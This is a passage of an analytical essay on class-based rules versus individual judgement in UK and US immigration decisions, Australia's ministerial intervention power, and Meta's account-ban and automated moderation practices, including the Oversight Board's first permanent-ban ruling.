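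| No. 2 of 2001 | Closer examination of passengers and detention while it took place | Roma, Tamils, Kurds, Somalis, Afghans, Albanians, Pontic Greeks, and ethnic Chinese with Malaysian or Japanese travel documents | Reviewed monthly | The names of the groups |
| 2011 | Closer examination of visa applications and passengers, and priority for removals | Nationalities on a list approved by the minister | Until revoked | The text, but not the list |
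| Syria, 2013 | Easier extensions of stay and changes of visa | Syrians already in Britain with temporary permission | One year | The text |

Lord Rooker, who took over responsibility for the No. 2 authorisation of 2001, told Parliament that he had reviewed it each month against statistics and intelligence and had since amended it (Hansard, *HL Deb 08 November 2001 vol 628 cc36-7WA*, 2001). But neither he nor Roche settled who counted as a member of a listed group, so officers had to decide at the passport desk. In Hansard's *HL Deb 09 May 2001 vol 625 cc193-5WA* (2001), Lord Lester asked how officers would identify Roma, and whether "Tamil" included Tamils from India as well as Sri Lanka.

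A further authorisation was in force from February 2004 until February 2011, when Damian Green, then immigration minister, replaced it with the Home Office's *Equality (Transit Visa, Entry Clearance, Leave to Enter...) Authorisation* (2011). The 2011 authorisation set numerical conditions for putting a nationality on the list. For visa applications, one condition was that refusals, other adverse decisions and breaches of immigration law by people of that nationality had exceeded both 150 in total and 50 for every 1,000 people admitted in at least one of the previous three months. For passengers, the limits were 50 in total and 5 per 1,000. The minister could also list a nationality because of specific intelligence or a sudden trend.

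These were published criteria of a sort, but a traveller could not use them. She would have needed monthly figures for her nationality and any relevant intelligence, and even then she could not have known whether the minister had put her nationality on the list. The Immigration Law Practitioners' Association reported in *Race Discrimination Authorisation* (2011) that the UK Border Agency refused to say which nationalities were on it. The association feared that someone could lose her application fee and flight without learning that her nationality had counted against her. Parliament could question Green about the authorisation because his name was on it, but members did not know whom it affected. A secret list is also hard to reconcile with *Lumba*, the Supreme Court's March 2011 ruling on unpublished policies, unless there is a compelling reason for secrecy.

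ILPA thought the secrecy could also hurt the government in court, because a judge who did not know which nationalities were on the list could not know that a minister had authorised the discrimination, and might have to find it unlawful. That assumes the government would rather lose a case than show a judge the list, which seems unlikely where compensation was at stake.

Its other, stronger criticism was that closer examination leads to more refusals, and refusals helped to keep a nationality on the list. Suppose the minister lists a nationality because of intelligence, in a month when it has 140 adverse events and 3,000 people admitted, which is below both limits for visa applications. Closer examination then raises the adverse events to 160 and cuts admissions to 2,980, which is about 54 adverse events per 1,000 people admitted. The nationality now meets the statistical condition as well,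 although the people applying have not changed.

A class-based authorisation can also help the people it covers. The Home Office's *Equality (Syria) Authorisation 2013* (2013) suspended certain time limits and restrictions on changing visas for Syrians who were already in Britain when civil war made it hard to go home. It also allowed officials to waive required documents that applicants could not obtain from Syria. It did not cover people who had entered illegally. People could tell whether they qualified by reading it, and a Syrian student did not have to persuade an official that her case was exceptional.

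It was also unusual in having an end date. The Home Office's *Immigration Directorate Instructions, Chapter 1, Section 11, Annex EE*, in a version from early 2013, lists eleven authorisations and similar arrangements then in force, four of which depended on separate lists of nationalities that a minister had approved. All but this one were to last until revoked. When an authorisation expires, a minister must decide whether it is still needed. Without an end date, it can stay in force after the minister who signed it has left office and the evidence for it is out of date, even if nobody has decided to keep it.

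### The officers at Prague Airport

In July 2001 British immigration officers began interviewing passengers at Prague Airport before they boarded flights to Britain. Czech citizens did not need visas, and asylum claims by Czechs had risen from 515 in 1998 to 1,200 in 2000. Nearly all the claimants were Roma. The officers refused entry to anyone they believed would claim asylum, and no airline would carry a person they had refused. Claims by Czechs at British entry points fell from more than 200 in the three weeks before the operation to 20 in the first three weeks after it began. Over the same three weeks, officers in Prague refused 110 travellers.

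The European Roma Rights Centre, a campaigning organisation in Budapest, and six Roma travellers challenged the operation. The House of Lords' judgment, *Regina v. Immigration Officer at Prague Airport and another* (2004), gives figures from an observer who watched most flights to Britain on 51 days between January and April 2002. Officers refused 68 of the 78 Roma he counted (87 per cent) and 14 of 6,170 other passengers (0.2 per cent). They took 80 per cent of the Roma aside for a second interview, but fewer than 1 per cent of the others.

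The observer, himself Roma, identified Roma passengers by their appearance and dress, so he may have missed some. Such errors could not explain the gap, because even if he had missed 100 Roma whom officers let through, the refusal rate for Roma would still have been 38 per cent. The government could question his figures but had none of its own, because officers had not recorded anyone's ethnic origin.

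The No. 2 authorisation seemed to give the government an obvious defence. It named Roma and had a section on people who wished to travel to Britain. On 4 October 2001, Lord Rooker told Parliament that it authorised discrimination in decisions on whether to grant people leave to enter before they arrived (Hansard, *HL Deb 04 October 2001 vol 627 cc57-8WA*, 2001). When the claimants went to court two weeks later, they assumed the officers in Prague were using the authorisation and challenged its validity.

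The government replied that the authorisation did not apply to the Prague operation, and that the officers were not discriminating. The trial judge agreed. In the Court of Appeal, the majority accepted that officers inevitably treated Roma with more suspicion, but thought the reason was that Roma were likely to seek asylum, not that they were Roma.

The House of Lords rejected this distinction. Baroness Hale, who gave the main opinion on discrimination, said the officers knew whom to treat more sceptically because the passengers were Roma. The law requires officers to treat each person as an individual even if a generalisation about the group is often true, and a good reason for the suspicion is no defence.

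Before the Lords heard the case, the government searched again and disclosed documents that weakened its position. Staff instructions told officers that they could discriminate against a person for belonging to a listed group if they thought it warranted, without any further statistics or intelligence. The training slides stressed the importance of the authorisations. No one had told the officers in Prague that the authorisation did not cover their work, or instructed them to ask everyone the same standard questions first. Lady Hale concluded that the operation was "inherently and systemically discriminatory and unlawful".

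The ruling was narrower than readers might infer from the refusal figures. Lady Hale said the difference in refusals would be objectionable only if officers had wrongly refused some Roma or wrongly admitted some non-Roma, and the court did not know whether they had. Lord Carswell limited his agreement to how officers questioned Roma and for how long. The claimants lost their separate argument that the operation breached refugee law.

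A test by the Roma Rights Centre suggests how the different questioning affected individual travellers. Two young women with similar incomes, amounts of money and travel plans went to the airport. The non-Roma woman got through after five minutes. The officer made the Roma woman confirm things that the other woman had not had to confirm, and refused her. One pair cannot prove a pattern, but the result is consistent with the observer's figures.

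The Lords did not decide whether the authorisation could have protected the officers, because the government had disclaimed it. If the government had relied on it, the parties would have argued about whether the authorisation was valid and whether officers had stayed within its terms. Relying on it would have been a better defence than denying any discrimination, but the government would have had to admit that officers were singling out Roma.

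Prague is also a warning for supporters of named sign-off. An officer met each traveller, could ask any question and could approve entry, but the officers still judged travellers partly as members of a class.

### Nationality in the visa-sorting tool

The visa streaming tool automated this kind of class-based treatment. The Home Office justified the tool's use of nationality by citing a ministerial authorisation, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Applicants of a listed nationality automatically received a red rating, and for others nationality could contribute to a red or amber rating. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office admitted having such a list but did not name the countries. The Border Agency had likewise refused to name countries nine years earlier.

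About 99.5 per cent of applications with a green rating succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of those with a red one. The gap does not prove that the rating caused refusals, because a tool that correctly identified weak applications would also produce one. But officers had to justify approving a red application to someone more senior, so going against the rating meant extra work, whatever the application's quality.

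Foxglove, the legal organisation that represented the challengers, argued that this took the tool outside its authorisation. The minister had authorised a "more rigorous examination" by nationality, not different decisions. Foxglove also cited a 2017 report by the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. According to the blog, the inspector found that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". Neal (2023), a later inspector, describes the same passage in *An inspection of visit visa operations* as a concern that it might become one, which gives the challengers less support. No court examined the question, because the Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020 while denying that it was discriminatory.

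The case also involved the circularity that ILPA had noticed in 2011. Visa refusals counted among the "adverse events" that could put a nationality on the list, and listed nationalities received the red ratings that more often ended in refusal. The blog compares this with algorithms that learn from their own results, but the loop did not require a tool that learned. Officials could count the refusals, the minister could then approve a list based on them, and a fixed program would have applied that list just as well.

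For about a year after the withdrawal, officials sorted visit visa applications without using nationality. They asked whether the applicant had travelled to Britain or Ireland or lived in certain other European countries in the last five years, whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of her annual income, whether she or her sponsor had worked for the past two years, and whether she would stay less than a month. Applications with at least three favourable answers out of four went to a junior decision-maker and the rest went to a more senior one, and an applicant could read the questions and predict which would get hers.

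The Home Office resumed using nationality to sort visa applications in October 2021 under a new ministerial authorisation, and a month later a database partly automated the sorting. Neal found 42 risk profiles in use at the end of 2022. Of these, 41 sent applications to the more senior grade as "complex", and none of the 41 relied on nationality alone. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain place, because about 6 per cent of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. The other 94 per cent faced the same extra scrutiny and probably a longer wait. Neal's inspectors could not see how the profile dealt with the risk, since it included no specific checks for the decision-maker to make. The Home Office replied that sending the application to a more senior officer was itself additional scrutiny.

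Neal thought the new system appeared to comply with equality law and that officers were generally deciding applications on their merits. A manager called it "legally bulletproof", but 13 of the profiles were past their review dates, by more than 47 weeks on average, and managers were sending one age group's applications to the quicker queue under a rule that was not in the published policy. The minister had authorised closer examination of certain nationalities, but officials wrote the profiles.

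The new list of nationalities is based on asylum claims and on refusals under specified immigration rules, not on all refusals. This should weaken the feedback loop but not remove it, because officers will still find more grounds for refusing the applications they examine more closely.

### How volume turns a personal power into rules

Before the pandemic, Britain received about 2.5 million visit visa applications a year. If a minister spent one minute on each, a year's applications would take more than 20 years of full-time work. A law that required a minister to approve each decision to examine an applicant more closely because of nationality would in effect ban the practice. Parliament chose instead to let ministers authorise it for whole classes of people, though some people would welcome a ban.

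The minister's personal role has since shrunk. The minister approves a list that officials prepare from statistics. Managers told Neal that they refresh the list twice a year and that they planned in the long term to use the Immigration Rules to permit closer scrutiny of some nationalities. Those rules are made under the Immigration Acts, so under paragraph 17 they could authorise the scrutiny without a separate personal authorisation. Ministers must lay changes to the Immigration Rules before Parliament, which can reject them. If the new rules named the nationalities, they would probably serve applicants better than a minister's personal approval of a secret list, because the rules would be published.

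Under section 351 of Australia's Migration Act 1958, the immigration minister may replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the minister thinks this is in the public interest. The minister must exercise this power personally, but has no duty to consider any request. Like the waivers attached to American entry bans, the power exists for people whom the ordinary rules treat too harshly.

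Far more people asked for this help than a minister could consider. In 2016 the minister instructed officials to pass on requests that showed "unique or exceptional circumstances" and to close the others themselves. Officials closed the requests of Davis and another applicant under these instructions, so the minister never saw them.

In *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023), a majority of the High Court of Australia held that the officials had acted beyond their power. To decide whether someone's circumstances were exceptional enough, an official had to make much the same judgement about the public interest that Parliament had reserved for the minister. The minister's written instructions could not authorise this, because the minister had no power to delegate that judgement to the department. The British provision expressly allows a minister to authorise others to act in a class of cases,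 and section 351 has no equivalent.

The ruling did not require the minister to read every request. A minister may decide in advance not to consider a class of requests, provided that officials can identify the class without weighing the public interest themselves. For example, a minister could tell officials to close any repeat request made within a year, because they would only have to check the dates, but not to close "unpersuasive" requests, because they would then have to judge the public interest.

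Lawful instructions of this kind could leave some applicants worse off. Under a test of exceptional circumstances, an official at least has reason to look for what is unusual about a person's life, as an approver might notice the seller's burned warehouse. A fixed rule about repeat requests would turn away someone who fell seriously ill a month after her first request failed, and the minister would never hear about the illness. The court stopped officials from exercising the minister's personal power, but it could not give the minister more time to exercise it.

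## Entry bans with individual exceptions in the United States

Section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets the president suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" (people who are not American nationals) if he finds that their entry would be detrimental to the interests of the United States. No one has to make a finding about any individual member of the class. Recent presidential bans have defined the class mainly by nationality and let officials make exceptions for individuals.

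Many other grounds for refusal in the same Act depend on the applicant's individual circumstances. One bars people who have given material support to a terrorist organisation, so an official must establish what the applicant did. Under a nationality ban, the official need only check the applicant's passport and the type of visa she wants, which a program could also do. Her own circumstances matter only if she asks for an exception.

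### The three tests of 2017

Proclamation 9645, which President Trump signed on 24 September 2017, barred many nationals of Chad, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Somalia, Syria, Venezuela and Yemen. The restrictions varied by country. Iranians could still get student visas and Somalis could still visit, while for Venezuela the ban covered only certain officials and their families. The proclamation took full effect on 8 December 2017, and Chad came off the list in April 2018. President Biden revoked the ban in January 2021.

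People whom the ban covered could still enter with a waiver. According to the State Department's *Implementation of Presidential Proclamation 9645*, a report that Congress had required, applicants had to satisfy a consular officer that refusal would cause them undue hardship and that their entry would be in the national interest and would not threaten national security or public safety. Officers considered a waiver for everyone who was otherwise eligible for a visa, so there was no separate form.

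Deciding all three points took more than one official. AILA's *Applying for a Waiver Pursuant to Presidential Proclamation 9645* (2018), a guide by the American Immigration Lawyers Association, explains that the officer normally decided on hardship and national interest at the consulate. If the applicant passed both tests, the file went to the State Department's Visa Office for a security review. A consular manager then had to agree before the officer could issue the visa.

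The proclamation did not define undue hardship. In February 2018 the State Department told Senator Chris Van Hollen that applicants had to show an unusual situation that compelled them to travel immediately. More detailed guidance, obtained by lawyers through a freedom of information request, added that severe hardship in an applicant's own country was not enough. A Yemeni woman who told the officer about fighting near her home could therefore have given strong evidence of hardship and still not met the requirement.

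Officers did not have to accept additional documents. An immigration lawyer told Reuters journalist Yeganeh Torbati that the department was telling applicants it did not want their supporting material. Applicants had to prove their cases under tests they could not read in full. Trafficking victims in Britain faced a similar problem with the Home Office's unwritten 12-month rule.

### How many people received waivers

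Published waiver rates range from 2 to 11 per cent, partly because they measure different things. The first two rows below come from Torbati, the third from the State Department's report, and the last from testimony to Congress reported by The Washington Times (2019).

| Period from December 2017 | What the figure counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To April 2018 | Waivers issued | Visa applications by people subject to the ban | About 2% |
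| To 31 October 2018 | 2,216 people who met the tests | Nearly 38,000 applications that needed a waiver | 6% |
| To 31 March 2019 | 3,071 visas issued with a waiver | 60,275 applicants subject to the ban | 5.1% |
| To September 2019 | 7,679 waivers | More than 72,000 applicants from the listed countries | Just under 11% |

The apparent fall in the rate from 6 per cent in October 2018 to 5.1 per cent in March 2019 comes from a difference in what was counted. The 6 per cent includes 670 people who had met the tests but did not yet have their visas, and without them it would be about 4 per cent. The 5.1 per cent counts only visas issued, and its denominator includes people whom officers refused for unrelated reasons and people who qualified for an exception and needed no waiver. Of the roughly 45,700 applicants who needed a waiver, 6.7 per cent had received a visa by March 2019.

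Even that figure understates how many would eventually succeed. The department recorded applicants as refused while it was still considering them for a waiver, and its systems could not distinguish them from applicants whose refusal was final. More than 12,000 cases were in security review when the department wrote the report.

The waiver rate depends heavily on which applicants are counted. By September, about 5,100 applicants had qualified for exceptions, nearly 13,000 had failed on other grounds and some 17,000 were still waiting. Officials had denied waivers to more than 30,000. About one in five people who needed a waiver and had received an answer got one, roughly twice the share in the table.

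Waiver rates also differed widely by nationality. By March 2019, 1.3 per cent of Iranian applicants subject to the ban had received a visa with a waiver, compared with 14 per cent of Yemenis. The Yemenis may have found it easier to show hardship, because most of them wanted to immigrate, often to join relatives, while most of the Iranians wanted short visits.

But the difference persists within a single type of visa. In the State Department's figures for the main visa for spouses of American citizens, 8 Iranians had received waivers and 376 had been refused under the ban, a success rate of about 2 per cent. For Yemenis the figures were 400 and 1,686, or 19 per cent. Security reviews may have taken longer for Iranians, or consulates may have interpreted the hardship test differently. The totals cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the officers who signed the individual decisions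 may not have known about the gap.

### What the automated system changed

Edward Ramotowski, a senior State Department official, told Congress on 24 September 2019 that officials had issued half of the 7,679 waivers in the previous two months, when a new automated system came into use. Issuing the other half had taken about nineteen months.

The system handled part of the security test. Before it was introduced, several agencies reviewed applicants after their interviews, largely by hand. The State Department planned for software to screen applicants before the interview and determine whether they needed further security review. Consular officers still decided whether an applicant had shown undue hardship and whether her entry would serve the national interest.

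The increase in waivers is good evidence that the process became faster, but not that it became fairer. More than 12,000 cases had been waiting for security review, and according to AILA, applicants reached that stage only after passing the other two tests. Clearing a third of this queue would explain the whole increase, even if the software applied the same security standard as the manual reviewers.

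A count of waivers is not enough to judge whether the software was fair, because it doesn't measure how often the software delayed harmless people or cleared dangerous ones, or whether it treated similar applicants alike. The department could have run a sample of cases through both processes, with neither set of reviewers knowing the other's result, and compared the outcomes by nationality. Congress and the courts were also scrutinising the waiver process at the time, which may have led officials to act faster regardless of the software.

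Speed still mattered to applicants waiting for a decision. Immigrant rights groups had accused the administration of deliberately slowing applications, and a couple who had spent a year apart would have welcomed a quicker answer from a person or a machine. But the new system did not help applicants whom officers had rejected on hardship or national interest grounds.

### The waivers in the Supreme Court

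In June 2018, the Supreme Court upheld Proclamation 9645 by five votes to four in *Trump v. Hawaii*. The challengers argued, among other things, that the ban was motivated by hostility to Muslims. The majority asked whether the policy could plausibly serve a legitimate purpose apart from any such hostility, which is an easy standard for a government to meet.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, treated the waiver programme, as the proclamation described it, as one of several features that supported the government's claim to be protecting national security. Justice Breyer, in a dissent that Justice Kagan joined, wanted to know how officials were using the programme. He thought that the government's case would be stronger if they were granting waivers as the proclamation provided, and that a failure to do so would suggest the ban was not really about security.

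Breyer cited figures showing that officials had approved two waivers for 6,555 eligible applicants in the first month. He would have sent the case back to a lower court to establish the facts, or set the ban aside if he had to decide without them. The majority replied that his evidence was incomplete and did not affect its analysis. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, saw reason to suspect that the waiver programme was a sham.

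The same disagreement can arise over any strict rule that its makers defend by pointing to its exceptions. If the marketplace's help pages offered an appeal to sellers the program had suspended, the majority's approach would count that in the marketplace's favour, while Breyer would first ask how many sellers had won. His question is a better test of accountability, because an exception that officials hardly ever grant does little to correct an overly broad rule. But the majority was answering a narrower question, in an area where American courts give presidents unusual latitude.

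### Exemptions from the terrorism bars

Under the terrorism provisions, officials made exceptions for whole categories of people because the law defined terrorism so broadly. *DHS Changes Policy for Immigrants Held in Limbo for Terrorism-Related Bars*, a statement by the American campaigning organisation Human Rights First, explains that "terrorist activity" includes any unlawful use of armed force for a purpose other than personal enrichment. A non-state group that uses such force counts as a terrorist organisation even if the government has never listed it, and peaceful help to the group can also count as terrorist activity.

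The bars therefore applied to children whom rebels had abducted for forced labour, to doctors who had treated fighters, and to Iraqis who had fought alongside American forces against Saddam Hussein. The legal definition covered these people, so they were not false positives. Congress responded in 2005 by letting the government grant discretionary exemptions, and widened that power at the end of 2007.

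At first the government used the power cautiously. In April 2007 the Secretary of Homeland Security allowed exemptions for people who had supported officially listed terrorist groups under duress, for example by handing over money at gunpoint. But the agencies involved agreed to grant exemptions only when they had already assessed the group's security implications. Applicants threatened by other groups had to wait, however clear the threat was.

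The Secretary dropped this condition in December 2008. Aytes (2009) explained the change to field offices in *Revised Guidance on the Adjudication of Cases involving Terrorist-Related Inadmissibility Grounds*. Aytes was then acting deputy director of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides many immigration applications. Each duress exemption still needed two levels of supervisory review, and a working group could examine cases to keep decisions consistent across offices.

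Aytes also told offices to keep several kinds of case on hold, including those of people who had voluntarily given medical care to members of terrorist organisations and those of people who had acted under duress in ways other than giving material support, such as joining military training. Officers could not decide these cases themselves. If an applicant asked for a decision or sued for one, the file would go to headquarters.

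Over the next five years, the government published exemptions for many of these situations. USCIS's web page *Terrorism-Related Inadmissibility Grounds (TRIG)* dates the exemptions for fundraising, recruitment and military training under duress to January 2011, and the one for medical care to October 2011. In February 2014 the government added exemptions for "limited" and "insignificant" support to groups it had not officially listed. Limited support can include ordinary business dealings, so a shopkeeper who sold bread to rebels might qualify.

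The agency's *Terrorism-Related Inadmissibility Grounds Exemptions* lists eight such situations and fifteen entries for named groups and alliances, including one entry that covers ten organisations. An exemption for a named group helps people connected with that group, while an exemption for medical care can help a doctor regardless of which militia her patient belonged to.

Officers still decide each case individually under these categories. The Federal Register notice *Exercise of Authority Under Section 212(d)(3)(B)(i)* (2014) sets eleven conditions for exempting insignificant support. An applicant can check several of them in advance, including whether she provided weapons or intended to further violence. The last condition is that she deserves an exemption in "the totality of the circumstances", and officers have discretion in applying all eleven.

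The Secretary of State and the Secretary of Homeland Security signed the notice, so two named cabinet members are accountable for the criteria, while officials decide individual cases. The law also requires a yearly report to congressional committees on the people exempted. But the notice gives applicants no right they can enforce in court, and the government can withdraw the exemption without warning.

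Human Rights First says the exemption process has helped thousands of people. The process left out people who had voluntarily given significant help to an unlisted group that had no group exemption. USCIS used to hold their applications in case a future exemption covered them, but later announced that it would start denying them.

Many of these applicants had already told the government the same facts and had since lived in the United States for years as refugees or people granted asylum. Anwen Hughes of Human Rights First objected to keeping them waiting indefinitely and to giving up on further exemptions. Denying their applications would clear the backlog but leave in place the definition that caused it.

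### The entry proclamations of 2025 and 2026

The nationality bans of Trump's second term cover more countries than the 2017 ban and allow only more senior officials to grant exceptions. Trump issued Proclamation 10949 in June 2025 and expanded the ban in December with Proclamation 10998, *Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals*.

| | September 2017 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
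| Countries covered | 8 | 19 | 39, plus holders of Palestinian Authority travel documents |
| Immigrant visas for close family | Individual waiver | Exception for the whole category | Individual exception |
| Who may grant a national-interest exception | Consular or border officers, as part of a waiver | The Secretary of State or a delegate | The Secretary of State, the Secretary of Homeland Security or their delegates |
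| Is the applicant's hardship a separate test? | Yes | No | No |

The Attorney General can also grant exceptions for travel that involves the Justice Department, such as a witness's trip to a criminal trial. The December ban, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to people who were outside the United States without a valid visa when it took effect. Its exemptions include permanent residents, dual nationals who travel on another country's passport, many diplomats, and athletes going to the World Cup or the Olympics.

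The United States publishes the list of countries under its entry bans, but not the standard for adding a country. Niger faces a full ban with an overstay rate of 13.41 per cent for business and tourist visas, while Malawi faces only a partial ban despite a higher rate of 22.45 per cent. The White House described overstays as one factor among several and kept some of its other reasons classified. In 2011, by contrast, Britain published numerical limits but kept its list of nationalities secret.

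Even a clear standard would give an individual traveller little control over whether she can enter, because the ban depends largely on what her government does. Turkmenistan's citizens regained access to visitor and student visas after their government improved its identity checks and shared more information. A student from a banned country that made no such changes remains barred even if her own documents are reliable, unless she fits an exception.

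The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Presidential Proclamation Restricting the Entry of Foreign Nationals* quotes a June 2025 State Department cable telling officials that national-interest exceptions "should be used rarely". The cable's examples included travel for the US government and urgent medical care unavailable elsewhere. The cable became public only through a lawsuit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio delegated the power to grant these exceptions under the June ban to the assistant secretary for consular affairs, and later also to the assistant secretary responsible for refugees.

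Moving the decision to a more senior official makes it clearer who is responsible and may make exceptions more consistent. It also means the consular officer who interviews an applicant cannot grant the exception alone. Under the 2017 waiver, applicants could at least argue hardship to the person who would decide that part of their case.

The White House said it ended the family exception because poor records and corruption made family-based applications vulnerable to fraud. Families adopting children from abroad also lost their exemption. Case-by-case waivers remained available, according to its *Fact Sheet President Donald J. Trump Further Restricts and Limits the Entry* (2025).

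CBS News' *Families adopting internationally face more hurdles with Trump's latest travel bans* reported that in January 2026 the State Department promised to consider adoptions individually and give them priority. Adoption groups and members of Congress from both parties wanted a general exemption instead. The National Council for Adoption estimated that the ban and a separate visa freeze had halted the cases of more than 1,000 children. The government had replaced a category of exemption for these families with individual decisions, whereas under the terrorism bars it had published categories so that more people could qualify.

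Some proclamations allow exceptions for groups as well as individuals. Proclamation 10973 of September 2025 required a $100,000 payment for certain new foreign workers on H-1B visas, which are for specialist jobs. The Secretary of Homeland Security could exempt one worker, everyone at a company or a whole industry. An industry exemption is a class-based rule and, once published, can help workers who never asked for an exemption. Another proclamation, the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026), followed Proclamation 10973 on 18 September 2026.

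The December nationality ban requires officials to report to the President every 180 days on whether to keep the restrictions, but it does not require them to publish how many exceptions they grant. Congress obtained figures for the 2017 ban by requiring them in a spending law. Without similar figures, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are granting the exceptions that the White House cites to defend the current ban.

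Applicants have had limited success in court. In *Thein v. Trump*, people seeking visas allotted by lottery challenged the June 2025 ban. That August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan declined to help those whom officers had already refused, because American courts generally do not review consular visa refusals. She ordered the State Department to decide pending cases by 30 September and barred it from using the ban as a reason to refuse them.

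The proclamation applies only to people outside the United States, but the lists have also affected people who already live there. In late 2025 USCIS began treating the proclamation's concerns about a country as a significant factor against its nationals when deciding applications such as those for permanent residence. It also put many of their pending applications on hold, and in January 2026 it extended the hold to the countries added in December. The agency made exceptions, but hundreds of applicants sued.

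The travel ban on 39 countries was still in force on 1 September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. In January, the State Department had separately suspended immigrant visas for nationals of 75 countries because it considered them likely to depend on public benefits, but that policy failed in court in August.

Immigration law allows an officer to refuse someone who is likely to depend on public benefits, but the officer must consider that person's age, health, finances and skills. The department had instead given the same answer to everyone from a listed country. PBS News' *Federal judge vacates Trump policy that suspended processing of immigration visas* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that Rubio had required refusals of eligible applicants "without any basis in law". The judge also ruled that the policy unlawfully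 discriminated by nationality.

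## Account bans on large platforms

Unlike a visa officer, a private platform can usually choose whether to apply a fixed rule or judge each case individually. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does both when it bans accounts. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions independently, first ruled on a permanent ban in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026.

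Under Meta's rule-based system, an account can receive a strike when it breaks the company's content standards. The first strike usually brings a warning and later ones bring restrictions. Meta disables the account after a set number of strikes, with a separate limit for severe strikes. Strikes expire after a year. Meta can also disable an account for a single "egregious" violation, such as a credible threat of violence or child sexual exploitation content. It told the Board that it decides these cases individually, using factors such as "user behavior and recent activity".

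### Two threats that Meta missed

The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third called her a "whore". The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, and they passed her complaint to internal teams twice. The first time, Meta removed the third post and gave the account a strike. It identified the threats only on the second review, and then banned the account permanently.

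The strike system had not stopped the account's owner, who was close to the limit for a ban but had not reached it. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped him from broadcasting live. He could still publish ordinary posts, which is how he made the threats. Meta suspends Facebook accounts for increasing periods after repeated violations but does not do this on Instagram, so it had few penalties between a ban on live video and a permanent ban.

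Meta's published rules on account restrictions were inconsistent and incomplete. According to one page of its Transparency Center, a user might lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, but another page put the threshold at ten strikes. A Facebook user with six strikes and a 30-day restriction therefore could not tell whether Meta had made a mistake. The listed restrictions applied only to Facebook, although Instagram also counts strikes. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, pointed out that the Transparency Center did not disclose that Instagram has no temporary suspensions.

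Individual judgement failed for a different reason. Meta's staff had the journalist's complaint at the first review but did not act on the threats until the second. The Board thinks a lack of specific guidance may explain this. The first reviewers may also never have seen the threats, in which case better guidance would not have helped. When users report an account, Meta looks at only a limited number of its recent posts.

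The Board upheld the ban as the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe. But the case is a poor test of how Meta treats people it bans by mistake. Meta chose the case, and the Board heard from the journalist but not from the account's owner. Under its current rules, the Board cannot take appeals from users who have lost their accounts.

### The Board's five principles

The Board says that too much prescription can lead to "a robotic analysis" that misses signs of danger, while too much discretion lets reviewers reach different outcomes on the same information. It favours a more detailed framework that still lets reviewers consider context. English courts similarly allow an authority to adopt a precise policy if it will listen to new arguments. The Board also suggests long but temporary suspensions for egregious violations where there are mitigating factors.

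The decision sets out five principles for Meta and other platforms:

- Publish clear and complete rules on permanent bans, including strike limits and the factors that staff consider.
- Give banned users detailed reasons, and tell them whether automation or a government request played a part.
- Share information with other platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
- Offer fair appeals in which users can explain themselves in writing, with priority for human review in borderline cases.
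- Report how many accounts the company bans, separating bans for a single violation from bans for accumulated strikes.

If platforms share information, a user whom one platform wrongly reports as violent might lose accounts on several. The other principles would help people who have been wrongly banned, though none requires a person to approve a ban in advance. The Board says that rerunning the same automated process is not an effective way to review an appeal. It considers human review especially important when one violation is enough for a ban.

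More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many commenters said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content, although they had never posted any. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts, or Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board acknowledges that these reports are anecdotal, and people who comment on a case about bans are not a representative sample of users. Still, the comments matched complaints Board members had received since 2020.

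Meta had little to implement because the Oversight Board upheld the ban and made no formal recommendations in what it called a pilot. After the decision, the Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) still listed implementation as upcoming. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reported that it was unclear whether Meta planned any substantial changes. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

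### Meta gives software more of the work

According to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), Meta said in March 2026 that AI would judge more accounts and handle appeals. It later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work, the article reports.

That same month, Meta told Camille Hanson that it had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. She and her husband used the accounts, which had nearly a million followers, to run an English-teaching business from Portugal. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after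 The New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

Meta says that its new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations, and that older tools banned the five accounts the newspaper had asked about. The 13 per cent figure does not show how many mistakes Meta makes in total, or how many of them lead to the loss of an account rather than just a post. A person handling appeals might also correct some of the new tools' mistakes, so the comparison does not settle whether software should decide appeals too.

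On 17 October 2026, Meta's software suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that opposes President Trump, during a nationwide day of action to encourage early voting. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later, it instead blamed a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*. Meta said the tool had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, which resembled bot traffic.

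The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event* quotes the coalition's reply that it had posted only a handful of times. This answers Meta's first explanation better than its second, which was about reading. Meta also said that an automated re-review restored the account after about an hour, but the organisers had to wait longer to regain control of it. An automated re-review can therefore correct another program's mistake, presumably when it considers something the first check missed.

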